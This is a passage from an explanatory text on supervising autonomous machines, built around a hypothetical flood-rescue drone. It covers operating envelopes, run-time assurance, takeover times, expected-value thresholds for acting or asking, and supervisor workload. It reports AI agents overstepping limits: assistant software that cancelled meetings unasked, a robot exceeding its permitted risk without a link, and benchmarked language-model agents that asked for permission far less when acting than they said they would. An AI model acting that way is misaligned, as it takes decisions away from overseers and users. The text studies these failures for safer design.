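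Suppose the drone marks each street as searched after flying along it. A boat crew later finds a family under trees on one of these streets. The crew tells the ambulance team how many people are coming, but no rule requires it to tell the coordinator that the drone missed them. The coordinator's map still shows the street as searched, along with 30 others that have just as many trees, so the coordinator keeps sending boats elsewhere.

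Nothing has broken, and an investigator who looked only for a faulty part or a careless person might find neither. The drone has followed its instructions, the crew has rescued the family, and the coordinator has used the map correctly. The coordinator also has a goal, to leave nobody behind, and a means of action, to order a second search. But the coordinator gets no feedback from the crew, so the coordinator's model of the flooded town is wrong.

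The service could require crews to report every person they find on a street marked as searched. Within minutes, the coordinator could then send boats to the other streets with trees. The same reports should go to the flight safety manager, who can change the rule for marking a street as searched. Otherwise, the coordinator might solve the problem during one flood and a colleague would face it again in the next. The reports also help reveal the gradual erosion of limits, which no one would see from a single flight.

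Leveson's model is good for finding missing connections but less helpful for deciding who should answer for them. It treats blame as harmful to safety, since people who fear punishment may hide mistakes. That is a good reason to separate an investigation from a disciplinary hearing, but responsibilities still need to be assigned because somebody has to repair the missing connection.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

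The accident in McCarthy's thesis happened on the night of 22 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq. A Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado jet returning from a mission over Iraq, killing both crew members. Patriot is an American air-defence system whose radar and computer track incoming objects, classify them and guide missiles to intercept them.

The official British account is the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004). The battery's crew were watching for ballistic missiles when their screen showed an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar, coming straight at them. The system sent an electronic query that friendly aircraft are supposed to answer automatically, but received no reply. The crew had about one minute to decide and fired in self-defence, as their rules of engagement allowed.

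The British inquiry listed eight contributory factors. Several concerned the limits that others had set for the machine and its crew:

- **Classification.** The computer's criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world and were therefore very broad. The Tornado met them as it descended towards its base. The inquiry thought the criteria should have reflected the known threat from Iraq.
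- **Training.** Crews learned to react quickly, fire early and trust the system. They had practised on generic threats and had not focused on recognising false alarms.
- **Communications.** The battery's own communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. The crew reached their headquarters through a radio relay with a neighbouring battery and lacked the wider picture of the airspace.
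- **Identification.** The battery had not loaded the codes for one of the two identification methods. The other method was working on the ground, but the Tornado's equipment had probably lost power without warning its crew.

The formal lines of command were clear enough. An air operations centre in Saudi Arabia had tactical control of all air defence, and the land commander in Kuwait had operational command of the American batteries. But the right of self-defence let the isolated crew fire without asking either. They had the authority to destroy an aircraft but couldn't reliably find out whose it was.

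A person decided to fire, so the accident also shows how little human approval can add. The crew had the computer's classification, an unanswered query, one minute and training to trust the system. The inquiry concluded that if they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. Leveson's four conditions help explain why they didn't wait. The crew had a goal and a means of action, but poor feedback gave them a false model of what was approaching. The Tornado's crew had a similar problem, because they could follow the procedure for failed identification equipment only if they knew that theirs had failed.

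In a separate incident from the Tornado case, a Patriot battery shot down an American fighter, killing Lieutenant Nathan White (Arms Control Wonk, *Patriot Performance in Iraq*). In a third incident, Fox News reports, a Patriot system mistakenly tracked another American fighter, which bombed a radar in response.

The Defense Science Board (2005) examined all three incidents. It called the Patriot's missile defence a substantial success because batteries engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending. But it found the way the system operated a poor match for the war. The system was largely automatic and its operators had learned to trust the software, which would suit a heavy missile attack, but in Iraq there were nine missile engagements and some 41,000 coalition flights.

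This ratio affects how many of the system's alarms are false. If the system detects all nine missiles and misclassifies one friendly flight in 10,000 as a missile, it will raise about four false alarms, nearly a third of the total. If it misclassifies one in 2,000, it will raise about 20, more than two-thirds of the total. In an attack with 900 missiles and only 100 friendly flights, either error rate would produce almost no false alarms. The real error rate isn't public, but the example shows that an operator can be right to trust a system in one situation and wrong to trust it in another.

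None of the official findings made the battery's crew a moral crumple zone. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that the American investigation found no negligence and concluded that the crew had followed existing procedures. Caplin (2004), then a British defence minister, told Parliament that no single cause was to blame. This was fair to people who had followed their training and rules. But attributing the shootdown to many causes can also leave nobody with a duty to fix them.

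The identification equipment, for example, performed poorly, which the Defense Science Board called "not exactly a surprise" because many training exercises had already revealed the problem. The board was puzzled that there had always been too little support for a robust repair. People had evidently reported the problem upwards, but nobody with enough authority had acted on it.

After the Tornado accident, the head of the RAF's Strike Command recommended that every aircraft test its identification equipment with a control authority after take-off. Another recommendation was to modify the Tornado to warn its crew of any type of failure in the equipment. In May 2004 the Ministry of Defence said it was implementing the inquiry's recommendations. The Defense Science Board called for fixing the identification system, creating safe corridors for returning aircraft, sharing information better between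 air-defence systems, and giving operators more control over the Patriot, supported by new software, displays and training.

More operator control alone would have done little for the Tornado, since the operators who fired on it already had the final decision. It would help only if combined with the better information and training that the board also wanted. The rescue service can draw a similar conclusion about the streets with trees. It should name one person who must act on each known fault by a set date, and give that person the authority to ground the drone if the repair isn't made.

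## Setting the situations in which the machine may act

An operating envelope sets out the conditions in which a machine may act: the place, time and weather, the type of task, the people nearby and the state of communications. For example, a coordinator may send a drone to any flooded district, but not in a gale. A flight safety manager who can ground the drone needs these limits to know when to do so. If the machine leaves the envelope, it must stop, withdraw or pass control to a person, even if its last order was to carry on.

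### The model from automated driving

Automated driving has the most developed version of this idea, the operational design domain. California's regulations define it as the conditions in which an automated system is designed to operate properly, including the area, type of road, speed, weather and time of day. The manufacturer knows the machine best, and it proposes the domain when it applies for a permit, as the state's Public Utilities Commission, or CPUC (2026), explains. The Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) then reviews the application and issues the permit only if satisfied that the cars pose no unreasonable risk.

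Waymo's *Statement and Map of Operational Design Domain* (2026) describes the domain of the largest driverless taxi service in California. Within a mapped area, the domain covers all road types, speed limits and hours, and all rain and fog. The only weather it rules out is widespread snow or ice on the road. Waymo can tighten these limits at any time, for example around certain road features. If a car meets conditions outside the current limits, it is supposed to reach a "minimal risk condition", which normally means stopping in a reasonably safe place.

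A domain like this permits everything it doesn't exclude. It doesn't mention power cuts, floods, crowds or roadworks, so the cars may drive in all of them unless the company steps in. An envelope can instead permit only what it lists. This suits the rescue service better, since it has one drone and little time for testing, and an unfamiliar condition would keep the drone on the ground by default. The disadvantage is that the drone will sometimes stay on the ground when it could have flown safely.

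### An envelope for the drone

The service might write the following envelope. The figures are invented, and a real service would have to derive its own from tests.

| Condition | The drone may fly if | How it detects a breach | Fallback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place | It is over a flooded district and at least 100 metres from any active landing site | Satellite position, compared with a map | Fly back inside by the shortest permitted route |
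| Time | It is daylight, and the battery can get it home against the present wind | Clock, battery gauge and wind estimate | Fly home |
| Weather | Wind is below 10 metres a second and the camera can see 500 metres | Drift, motor effort and image contrast | Fly to the nearest dry landing point |
| Task | It is searching, filming, lighting a roof or relaying radio | Comparison of each order with a list | Refuse, and tell the sender |
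| People | It is at least 15 metres from everyone | Camera, and position beacons on the boats | Climb and move away |
| Communications | It has received a signal from the command post in the last ten seconds | Timer | Climb for 30 seconds to regain the link, then fly home at a fixed height |

The conditions affect one another. A drone that flies at speed *v* through the air needs a time of

*t* = *d* / (*v* − *w*)

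to cover a distance *d* against a headwind *w*. At 12 metres a second, a drone three kilometres from base gets home in 250 seconds in still air. Against a wind of 8 metres a second it needs 750 seconds. A rule that simply reserved a quarter of the battery for the return could be generous in the morning and leave the drone in the water by the afternoon, without the wind ever exceeding its own limit.

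### Noticing the limit and having somewhere to go

An envelope is of little use unless the machine, or someone watching it, can detect when the machine has left it. The drone can measure its position and battery charge, but it depends on people for other conditions, such as which landing sites are active, so the envelope has to name who will keep it informed. Faults in the drone's sensors are harder to notice. A fogged lens may produce a smooth grey picture with no warm shapes, which looks much like an empty street. The software therefore needs to check that the camera still picks up something, such as the outline of a roof on the map, before it marks the street as searched.

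The machine also needs a fallback that is safe where it is. Stopping is a reasonable fallback for a car in a quiet street but a poor one in the middle of a junction. Hovering keeps the drone out of the water but could leave it in a helicopter's path. The fallback also shouldn't depend on whatever has just failed. Flying home requires satellite positioning, so if a fault disables the radio and positioning, the drone needs another plan, such as landing slowly on the nearest flat roof with its lights on.

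Most fallbacks reduce what a machine may do, but *Meaningful Human Command* (2026) describes a military scenario in which a ground robot takes more freedom when it enters an area without communications. It relaxes some of its orders to serve the commander's broader intent and makes a detour that exceeds its permitted risk, which the commander approves afterwards. Armies expect good junior officers to behave this way, and a robot that turned back at every gap in radio coverage would be useless in many battles. But the robot in the scenario judges the situation correctly, and a commander can't check that while the link is down. The service could list beforehand what the drone may still do without a link, such as finishing its current street, so that the crews would know where it was likely to be.

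Some fallbacks need a person who is ready to take over. For example, if positioning fails but the camera and radio still work, the coordinator could steer the drone home by hand. To be ready, the coordinator must have the controls, know where the drone is, have practised, and not be busy with something else. If nobody can promise all this during a flood, the envelope shouldn't rely on manual steering.

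### A simple controller that takes over from a complex one

A machine can also hand control to another piece of software. In run-time assurance, a complex controller does the ordinary work while a monitor checks whether it is about to break a limit. If so, the monitor switches to a simple controller that engineers have tested thoroughly. *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001), by the computer scientist Lui Sha, explains the reasoning. Engineers have to establish only that the monitor, the switch and the simple controller work. They don't have to prove that the complex controller is always safe, which may be impossible if it contains a neural network.

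The flight controller that keeps the drone inside its district could work like this. The monitor has to act before the drone reaches the boundary, because the drone can't stop at once. If it flies at speed *v*, takes a time *r* to react and brakes at a rate *a*, it needs a distance of

*s* = *vr* + *v*² / 2*a*

A drone travelling at 15 metres a second, with a reaction time of half a second and braking of 3 metres a second squared, needs 45 metres to stop. At 5 metres a second it needs less than 7. A monitor that switched at a fixed distance of 20 metres would switch too late for a fast drone and earlier than necessary for a slow one. The designer would add a margin for wind and position errors.

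After the switch, the drone shouldn't return to the complex controller as soon as it is back inside the safe distance, because it could then alternate between the two controllers several times a minute, and nobody nearby could predict its next move. Designers usually require it to get well clear of the limit first, or wait for a person's permission.

Like any rule enforced from outside, run-time assurance covers only what the monitor can detect. It also needs a simple fallback action that is safe from every point at which the monitor might switch to it. A drone that can hover can brake, but an aeroplane must keep moving to stay in the air, so its simple controller has to keep flying it.

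### How long people take to take over

People take over more slowly than a backup controller, and their times vary much more. In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* (2017), Eriksson and Stanton asked 26 drivers in a simulator to take back control from an automated car at 70 miles an hour. There was no emergency, so the drivers could choose their moment. With nothing else to do, they took a median of about 4.6 seconds, and individual times ranged from about 2 to 26 seconds. When they were reading, the median rose to about 6 seconds. At 70 miles an hour a car travels about 800 metres in 26 seconds, so a designer who allowed only for the typical driver would have given the slowest one far too little time.

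Drivers in an emergency respond faster, but they may not respond correctly. Victor and colleagues tested this on a track in *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (2018). After half an hour of highly reliable automated driving, the car in front moved aside to reveal a stationary car or a large bag, which the automation did not avoid. Of the 76 drivers, 21 (28 per cent) hit it although they were looking straight at it. Instructions about the system's limits and reminders to keep watching didn't prevent this. Apparently these drivers saw the object but expected the car to deal with it. A warning therefore has to make clear that the machine won't act, because getting a person to look at the problem is not enough.

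These experiments concern drivers, and a rescue coordinator has a different job and a drone that can hover. The service should therefore time its own coordinators, and look at the slowest as well as the average. Until it has done so, the drone should be able to keep itself safe for at least half a minute after it asks someone to take over. (Whether the search can afford that wait is a separate matter.)

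A handover is also a common occasion for an automation surprise, in which a machine works as designed but does something its operator didn't expect. Often the operator is mistaken about which mode the machine is in. In 1992 an Airbus A320 flew into a mountain near Strasbourg, killing 87 of the 96 people on board. Investigators thought the crew had probably meant to set a descent angle of 3.3 degrees while the autopilot was in a mode in which "33" meant 3,300 feet a minute, a descent roughly four times as steep.

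Each fallback adds another mode, and with it another chance that the machine will surprise its team. A drone flying home on a failing battery looks the same to a crew in a boat as one flying to the next street. When a drone signals that it is dropping out, it should therefore also signal what it will do next and which orders it will still accept. It could use a flashing light as well as the radio, in case the radio has failed.

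### When the context changes and nobody is free to help

Some changes are so sudden that everybody is busy at once. If a dam breaks upstream, the coordinator has to get the boats to safety and can't supervise the drone. Durfee, Thakur and Goldweber (2021) studied this situation in simulation in *On Teammate-Pattern-Aware Autonomy*. They point out that a robot needs more autonomy at such a moment, because its operator has the least attention to spare, but that its teammates are also least able to cope with unexpected behaviour.

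In their example, a ground robot and ten soldiers are advancing north in a line, with the robot at the western end. An attack comes from the north-east. Under the team's standard procedure, the soldiers run west to safety while the robot moves east to observe the enemy, so they have to get past each other. Durfee and colleagues compared three ways for the robot to do this:

- **Ignore teammates when planning.** The robot heads straight east and halts whenever it is about to hit someone. It starts immediately but may have to stop ten times.
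- **Work out each teammate's plan on the spot.** The robot finds out where all ten are, infers where each will go, and plans around them. Its route is good, but it starts late.
- **Learn the pattern beforehand.** Before the mission, the robot's software samples many possible positions of the soldiers, works out what they would do from each, and records where people are likely to be over time. When the attack comes, the robot plans its own route around that pattern.

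The robot that used the pattern went north, out of the soldiers' way, then east, then south to its post. It travelled farther than the others but arrived sooner, because it neither paused for people nor spent time inferring ten separate plans. (A complete plan for every possible arrangement of the team would have been faster still to use, but there are too many arrangements to compute and store.)

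The advantage depended on the circumstances. With only one soldier in the way, the robot did better by taking the direct route and pausing once. If the model of how the soldiers behave was inaccurate, both methods that relied on it became less useful, and ignoring the teammates became relatively better. The pattern was also less useful if the sampled starting positions were unrepresentative. If the robot could move only east and west, it could use the pattern only to wait until everyone had passed. The method is worthwhile when there are many teammates, they keep to a few places, and the robot has another route that is only slightly longer.

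Teammates can help to create these conditions. In the simulations, a soldier who had to go diagonally could choose among several equally short paths. If every soldier finished the north–south part before turning east or west, their movements became more regular and the robot could make better use of the pattern. A working agreement can therefore include rules that make people more predictable, as well as the machine. For example, the rescue service could require all boats to leave by the two widest streets if the water rises suddenly, and have the drone stay above the roofs between them.

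But the simulated soldiers behaved rationally and independently, and frightened people may not. Drills would give the service some evidence of what its crews do, but crews may act differently when a dam is breaking. The drone should keep its ability to stop for a boat, even when the pattern suggests that none will be there.

### The San Francisco power cut

Fortune (2025) reported that a substation fire on 20 December 2025 cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, nearly a third of the utility's customers there. Traffic lights went dark, and some of Waymo's driverless cars stopped at junctions or in the middle of them. Other drivers had to swerve around the stopped cars.

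Waymo had designed its cars to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, and Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But sometimes a car would send a remote worker a request to confirm that it could proceed, and wait for the answer. Waymo had introduced this check as a precaution in its early deployment, and it had worked well during smaller power cuts.

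According to the timeline Waymo (2026) gave the CPUC, the first traffic lights failed around noon, and the cars had no notable trouble for several hours. At about 3 pm the company began calling some of them back because its own facilities had lost power. At about 5 pm, requests for confirmation rose far above the usual number and the answers slowed. Waymo suspended the service at about 5.55 pm. Between noon and 11 pm, 829 of its cars spent some time in the affected area, and they made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. That figure includes stops due to ordinary congestion as well as those related to dark signals. In over 96 per cent of cases the car eventually drove on by itself.

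The last figure suggests that most of the cars could handle the junctions and were waiting for permission. They failed together because their shared fallback relied on a limited number of people. A small staff can serve a large fleet if individual cars need help at unrelated moments, but a power cut makes hundreds of cars send the same request at once.

A simple queue shows how quickly this goes wrong. Suppose 70 workers each take 30 seconds to answer a request, or 140 requests a minute in total. At 130 requests a minute, they keep up. If demand rises by less than a quarter, to 160, the backlog grows by 20 a minute. After 15 minutes, 300 cars are waiting, and the last of them will wait more than two minutes. The real rates aren't public, and a real backlog would level off because a waiting car sends no new requests. But the staffing is plausible. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?*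 (2026) reports that the company had 70 remote operators for about 3,000 cars across the country in March 2026.

The power cut also disrupted other things a fallback might need. It knocked out mobile phone networks, as Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) points out, and cars that lose contact can't get an answer however many people are on duty. The line for emergency services was overloaded too, and KQED reports that one of the city's dispatchers spent 53 minutes on hold. Staff or tow trucks had to retrieve 62 cars, and emergency workers moved two more.

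The fleet as a whole had left the conditions in which its fallback worked, even though no single car had clearly left its operational design domain, which didn't exclude dark signals. An envelope written for one machine can easily fail to cover this, so a service with many machines also needs a limit on how many may depend on the same person at once. If the rescue service bought ten drones, a loss of satellite positioning could leave all ten needing one coordinator to steer them home.

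### What changed afterwards

Waymo told the CPUC that a sudden rise in requests about dark signals now triggers an alert, and that staff can mark a region as blacked out, which gives cars there the context to proceed with fewer requests. This loosens a limit on each car to make the fleet safer, which seems right given how many dark signals the cars had already crossed. It also means that a car in a blackout has less human checking when it misjudges a junction.

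The state also changed its rules, though work on them had begun before the power cut. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) announced that local emergency officials may declare a zone closed to driverless cars. The manufacturer must direct its fleet to leave within two minutes of the message, and must answer calls from emergency services within 30 seconds. The closed zone is a useful addition to an envelope because people who know about an emergency can use it to pass that information to the machines. It would have helped less with cars already stuck at a junction, waiting for an answer.

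The DMV can now shrink a company's operational design domain, hours or fleet, whereas previously it could only suspend or revoke the permit (California State Assembly, *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations*, 2026). Companies must also report when a car is immobilised in a traffic lane, and whether several were immobilised together, but a stop counts only if somebody has to retrieve the car or drive it. Most of the 1,593 long stops would therefore probably not have appeared in the reports, even though other drivers were stuck behind the cars. The CPUC's measure captures such stops better because it counts any stop of two minutes or more in which a car can't proceed without help.

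On 11 November 2026 the DMV used its new power to bar Waymo from California's freeways after the company's cars had repeatedly entered active construction zones, in one case three cars together. According to ABC News' *Waymo driverless cars barred from California freeways following series of troubling incidents* (2026), the cars did so despite earlier restrictions and corrections. Waymo said there were no collisions or injuries. It may return once it provides evidence that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones.

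### Demonstrations and incomplete lists

Schraagen uses self-driving cars as a warning about military AI. Companies promised full autonomy within a few years and tested mostly in sunny places, but then kept meeting new rare situations, which engineers call edge cases. To explain this, Schraagen quotes the safety researcher David Woods, who said it is easy to demonstrate almost anything if the conditions are idealised enough. Schraagen thinks war is worse because it destroys the stable conditions and plentiful data that AI relies on.

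Schraagen's suggestion that the promised technology might never materialise now looks too pessimistic. By August 2026 Waymo was running driverless cars in 15 American cities, according to The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026). The company reports that its cars have 88 per cent fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers in San Francisco. But Schraagen's warning about edge cases, such as broken traffic lights, has held up well.

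A fix for one unusual situation doesn't cover the next. On 4 July 2026, six months after the changes for power cuts, more than 30 Waymo cars got stuck in a car park during San Francisco's fireworks, and others blocked streets as the crowds left. The mayor wrote to the state that "regulating for typical conditions is no longer enough" (KQED, *San Francisco Mayor Daniel Lurie Calls on State*, 2026). Waymo's operational design domain had included all rain. In November, however, the company paused its service in the city again, this time because cars had got stuck on flooded streets (Campbell, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*, 2026).

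An envelope is worth writing even though its list of conditions will never be complete, because it can still prevent the failures that people have thought of. The list can also include signs that something may be wrong, whether the cause is a power cut, a crowd or a flood. These signs include a sudden rise in requests for help, sensors that disagree, and a machine that makes much less progress than expected. Waymo's new alert looks for requests about dark signals. An alert for any unusual cluster of stopped cars might have caught the fireworks as well.

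Such general signs cause false alarms, especially in floods, where unusual readings are common. A drone that flew home at each one would hardly search at all. The service could match the response to the sign. For example, the drone might slow down and report when its progress drops, and go home only when its position estimate or camera is no longer reliable. Somebody should also be able to close part of the envelope by hand, because a boat crew may be the first to notice a new danger, such as a fallen power line.

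## Deciding when the machine acts, asks or hands over

Even inside its operating envelope, a machine can make wrong decisions. For each decision, it can act, ask a person first, or hand the decision over. Asking about everything takes so much of people's time and attention that the machine is little help, but if it never asks, it will make mistakes that a person could have prevented.

### When acting is worth the risk

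According to decision theory, a machine choosing whether to act, ask or hand over should pick the option with the highest expected utility. *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) applied this rule to LookOut, a program that read a user's email and could make calendar appointments. LookOut estimated the probability that the user wanted an appointment and, depending on that estimate, did nothing, asked the user, or opened the calendar and filled in its best guess.

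Let *p* be the probability that an action is right. Let *G* be what acting gains over doing nothing if the action is right, and *L* what it loses if the action is wrong. Acting beats doing nothing when *pG* is greater than (1 − *p*)*L*, which is the same as

*p* > *L* / (*G* + *L*)

Suppose the drone carries a single raft and sees people on several roofs. Dropping the raft to the group that needs it most is worth 10. Dropping it anywhere else is worth −100, because there is no second raft for the people in most danger. Doing nothing is worth 0. If the drone can't ask anyone, it should drop the raft only when its confidence that it has picked the right group is above 100/110, or about 91 per cent. At 95 per cent, acting is worth 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 100 = 4.5.

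Suppose the drone can ask the coordinator, who chooses the right roof 99 per cent of the time, and the interruption reduces the value of the outcome by 2. Asking is then worth 0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 100 − 2 = 6.9, so the drone should ask even though it is confident enough to act alone. If the answer comes instantly, acting alone is better only when the drone's confidence is above about 97.2 per cent.

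If each minute of waiting reduces the value of the outcome for the people on the roof by 1, asking at 95 per cent confidence is better than acting only when the answer takes less than 2.4 minutes. At 92 per cent, acting is worth just 1.2, so the drone should wait up to 5.7 minutes for an answer.

A coordinator who can only approve or reject the drone's choice is less useful when that choice is probably bad. With a rejected drop worth 0 and the other figures unchanged, asking is worth 10.9*p* − 3. This gives two thresholds, as in Horvitz's scheme. The drone should keep searching when *p* is below about 28 per cent, ask when it is between 28 and 98 per cent, and act when it is above 98 per cent.

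The thresholds also depend on the situation. If a roof is about to collapse, failing to make a drop that would have been right now does harm. Suppose that harm counts as a loss of 90. Compared with not acting, acting then gains 100 when it is right and loses 100 when it is wrong, so if the machine has no one to ask, the threshold for acting falls from 91 to 50 per cent. Horvitz describes similar shifts in an office. The threshold rises when someone is deep in other work, because an unwanted interruption is worse for them. A missed chance to help is worse for someone in a hurry, so the threshold falls.

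Choosing the values is the difficult part. Anyone who sets a threshold of 91 per cent has in effect decided that a wrong drop is ten times as bad as a right drop is good. The rescue service should make this judgement before the flood, and the flight safety manager should be accountable for it. LookOut let its users either enter the values or set the thresholds directly. Setting the thresholds is probably easier for most people.

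### When the machine's confidence is wrong

The rule requires the machine's confidence to match how often it is right. Suppose the drone's software reports 98 per cent confidence in a group of drops of which only 90 per cent are right. It calculates that each drop is worth 7.8 on average, so it acts without asking. The drops are actually worth −1 on average. Asking would have been worth 6.9, so the overconfidence lowers the average value of each decision by 7.9.

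The opposite error does much less harm. If the software reports 90 per cent when it is right 98 per cent of the time, it asks and gets 6.9 instead of 7.8, a loss of 0.9. A designer who doubts the software's estimates should therefore adjust them downwards, at least while the coordinator has time to answer the extra questions.

Language-model agents often fail to notice that they need to ask. In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) put three to five gaps in each of 300 programming and database tasks by removing information or making it ambiguous or contradictory. In one task, the agent had to count the "quick pit stops" in a set of races without being told what counted as quick. The agent could ask a simulated colleague, who answered only questions that addressed a gap.

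The four models solved between 86 and 91 per cent of the database tasks within three tries when they had all the information. When they had to ask for it, the best, Claude Opus 4.6, solved 39 per cent. GPT-5.3-Codex, which asked about only 14 per cent of the gaps, solved 5 per cent. An agent had to resolve every gap to pass, so missing one counted the same as missing several. These models are no longer the latest, but the pattern fits the raft example. One of the main failures was a confident false belief, and an agent that wrongly thinks it knows what "quick" means has no reason to ask.

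Rewarding agents for every gap they find would encourage them to ask about everything. Trinh and colleagues therefore combine precision *P*, the share of questions that are relevant, with recall *R*, the share of gaps the agent resolves, in the score 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*). An agent that resolves four of five gaps by asking 50 questions, of which four are relevant, scores only 14.5 per cent. When the researchers trained a smaller model to raise this score, it asked better questions and completed more tasks, including tasks of a kind it had not trained on. Training therefore seems able to correct poor judgement about asking, at least partly.

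An agent that knows every relevant fact may still need to ask for permission. *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) gave ten models 156 short scenarios and four possible responses: act, ask permission, request a missing fact, or refuse. Many scenarios came in pairs that differed in one feature. For example, a user asks an agent to clean up generated files, and the agent is about to move a file to the Trash, where it can be restored, in one version and delete it permanently in the other.

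The expected-value rule implies that an agent should ask more often when an action is irreversible or the stakes are high. Making the action irreversible reduced how often the models chose to act by 17 to 63 percentage points, depending on the model, and raising the stakes reduced it by 0 to 65 points. Whether other people would see the result made almost no difference, although it was what mattered when Team Agent shared the link to an unfinished poster. The figures for stakes and reversibility are rough because more than half of those pairs also changed something else.

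More worryingly, every model Pochampally tested stopped to ask less often when carrying out a task than when judging a proposed action. The scenarios were the same, but the models first said what they would do and then acted using simulated tools. For one model, the rate of asking fell from 47.5 to 4.2 per cent. A rescue service that tested its drone's software by asking what it would do with the raft could therefore greatly overestimate how often it would stop to ask.

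In the same study, three of the models were 97 to 100 per cent accurate when a written policy determined the right decision. Writing "ask before dropping the raft" into the working agreement is therefore safer than relying on the software to infer it from the stakes. The drone should also say which kind of answer it needs. In Pochampally's tests, a plain "yes" settled 97.5 per cent of simple requests for permission, but worked far less reliably when a question also asked for a fact. If the drone asks, "Shall I drop the raft, and on which roof?", "yes" leaves the roof undecided.

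### Planning for an answer that may not come

The raft calculation assumed that the coordinator would answer. If no answer comes, a machine that waits indefinitely may hold up everyone else, and one that always acts after a fixed wait may make the mistake that asking was meant to avoid. *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe, 2011) reports both problems in an office.

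Their system, Electric Elves, gave members of a research group in California software assistants called Fridays. Each Friday could reschedule its user's meetings, volunteer the user for presentations and order lunch. It learned from examples what its user would decide, and when the user wanted to be asked. At first, a Friday that had asked a question waited for as long as it took, while the user's colleagues sat in a meeting room with no idea whether the user was coming. The researchers then had it act by itself after five minutes without an answer, which led to new failures:

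- One Friday cancelled a meeting with the division director because it had generalised too far from its examples.
- Another cancelled the group's weekly meeting when the five minutes ran out.
- A third postponed a meeting almost 50 times, by five minutes each time.
- A fourth volunteered its user for a presentation that the user didn't want to give.

The researchers replaced the fixed rule with *transfer-of-control strategies*. A strategy is a sequence of steps, planned in advance, that can include asking someone, waiting for a set time, changing the team's plans, and acting. Changing the plans, for example by postponing a meeting by 15 minutes, reduces the harm a late decision does. To compare strategies, the assistant has to estimate how good each possible decision-maker's choice would be, how soon that person is likely to answer, how much waiting would harm the team, and how much harm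 changing the plans would itself do.

The raft example shows why a sequence can be better than a single choice. Suppose the drone is 95 per cent confident and each minute of waiting adds a penalty of 1. The coordinator answers after one minute 80 per cent of the time, and after ten minutes otherwise. The drone can also call a nearby boat to wait beside the roof. This adds a penalty of 1, because the boat has to leave its own street, but it keeps the people safe until the coordinator answers.

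| Strategy | Worth if the answer takes 1 minute | Worth if it takes 10 minutes | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act at once | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| Ask and wait as long as necessary | 5.9 | −3.1 | 4.1 |
| Ask, then act if there is no answer after 1 minute | 5.9 | 1.5 | 5.0 |
| Ask, then call the boat after 1 minute and keep waiting | 5.9 | 4.9 | 5.7 |

Acting at once is better than waiting indefinitely, but both sequences are better than either. The third strategy treats silence as permission to drop the raft, so the service would have to approve that step in writing. The fourth avoids this problem if a boat is near.

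Scerri and colleagues proved that no strategy is best in every case. The machine should take a decision back once the harm from further waiting would outweigh the benefit of the person's better judgement. Gaining extra time helps most when the person is moderately likely to answer. It is unnecessary if an answer is almost certain to come soon, and wasted if an answer is very unlikely. In their model, for a small meeting with the user in the office, acting alone had a value of 14.8, asking and waiting indefinitely −277, and asking and then acting 41.9. For a large meeting with the user out of the department, asking first had no higher value than acting alone.

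The new Fridays calculated the best next step for each situation. The calculation heavily penalised wrongly cancelling a meeting, so a Friday would ask before cancelling. It also penalised each postponement more than the last, which favoured one long delay over dozens of short ones. A Friday could not postpone a meeting a fourth time. Users could add absolute limits, and some users prohibited moving meetings into the lunch hour.

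Ten people used the system heavily for about seven months in 2000, and it monitored nearly 700 meetings. For most users, about half of the meetings were postponed or cancelled, and a Friday acting alone usually made at least half of those changes. None of the four kinds of failure happened again. These results are encouraging, but the researchers were among the users and had no comparison group. Some people also started coming to meetings a minute or two early, in case their Friday decided they were late and postponed the meeting for everyone.

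A strategy that changes with every situation is hard for teammates to predict, but a simple one is sometimes enough. The researchers found that the relevant costs and response times hardly varied when Electric Elves chose presenters, so they could replace the calculation with three lines of code for "ask, then act". The rescue service could similarly work out the best sequence for each of a few common cases beforehand and teach these sequences to the crews. A boat crew that knows the drone will call for help after a minute without an answer can prepare for the call.

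If a strategy ends with the coordinator steering the drone by hand, its timings should also allow for the slowest takeover the service has measured.

### How many machines one person can supervise

Interrupting the coordinator cost 2 in the raft example, but the real cost depends on what else the coordinator has to do. A standard estimate of how many machines one person can supervise, known as *fan-out*, uses two times. Neglect time, *NT*, is how long a machine works acceptably without attention. Interaction time, *IT*, is how long the person needs to deal with it. The number of machines is then

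*N* = *NT* / *IT* + 1

If each drone works alone for four minutes and then needs 30 seconds of attention, one coordinator can supervise 4/0.5 + 1 = 9 drones. While the coordinator attends to one drone, the other eight are working. The number falls to five if the coordinator needs another 30 seconds to recall what each drone was doing, or if each drone needs attention after two minutes instead of four.

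Even these figures are upper limits, because they assume that the drones take turns, when in practice several may send requests at once. If requests arrive at random and vary in length, a standard queueing model gives an average wait of almost a minute before the coordinator starts on a request with nine drones, and about 18 seconds with five. A coordinator with nine drones also has hardly any time left for the boats.

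The drone's decision to ask depends on how quickly the coordinator will answer, but answers slow down when every drone asks more often. Drones that each consider only their own benefit will therefore ask too often. The service can correct for this by raising the penalty for an interruption when the queue is long, so that the drones settle minor questions themselves. They should not settle the raft question that way merely because the coordinator is busy. It would be better to fly fewer drones or add a second coordinator.

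### When people approve everything

Fan-out measures whether a person has time to answer, but an answer is useful only if the person has thought about the request. People who receive many requests for approval tend to stop reading them, a problem known as *approval fatigue*.

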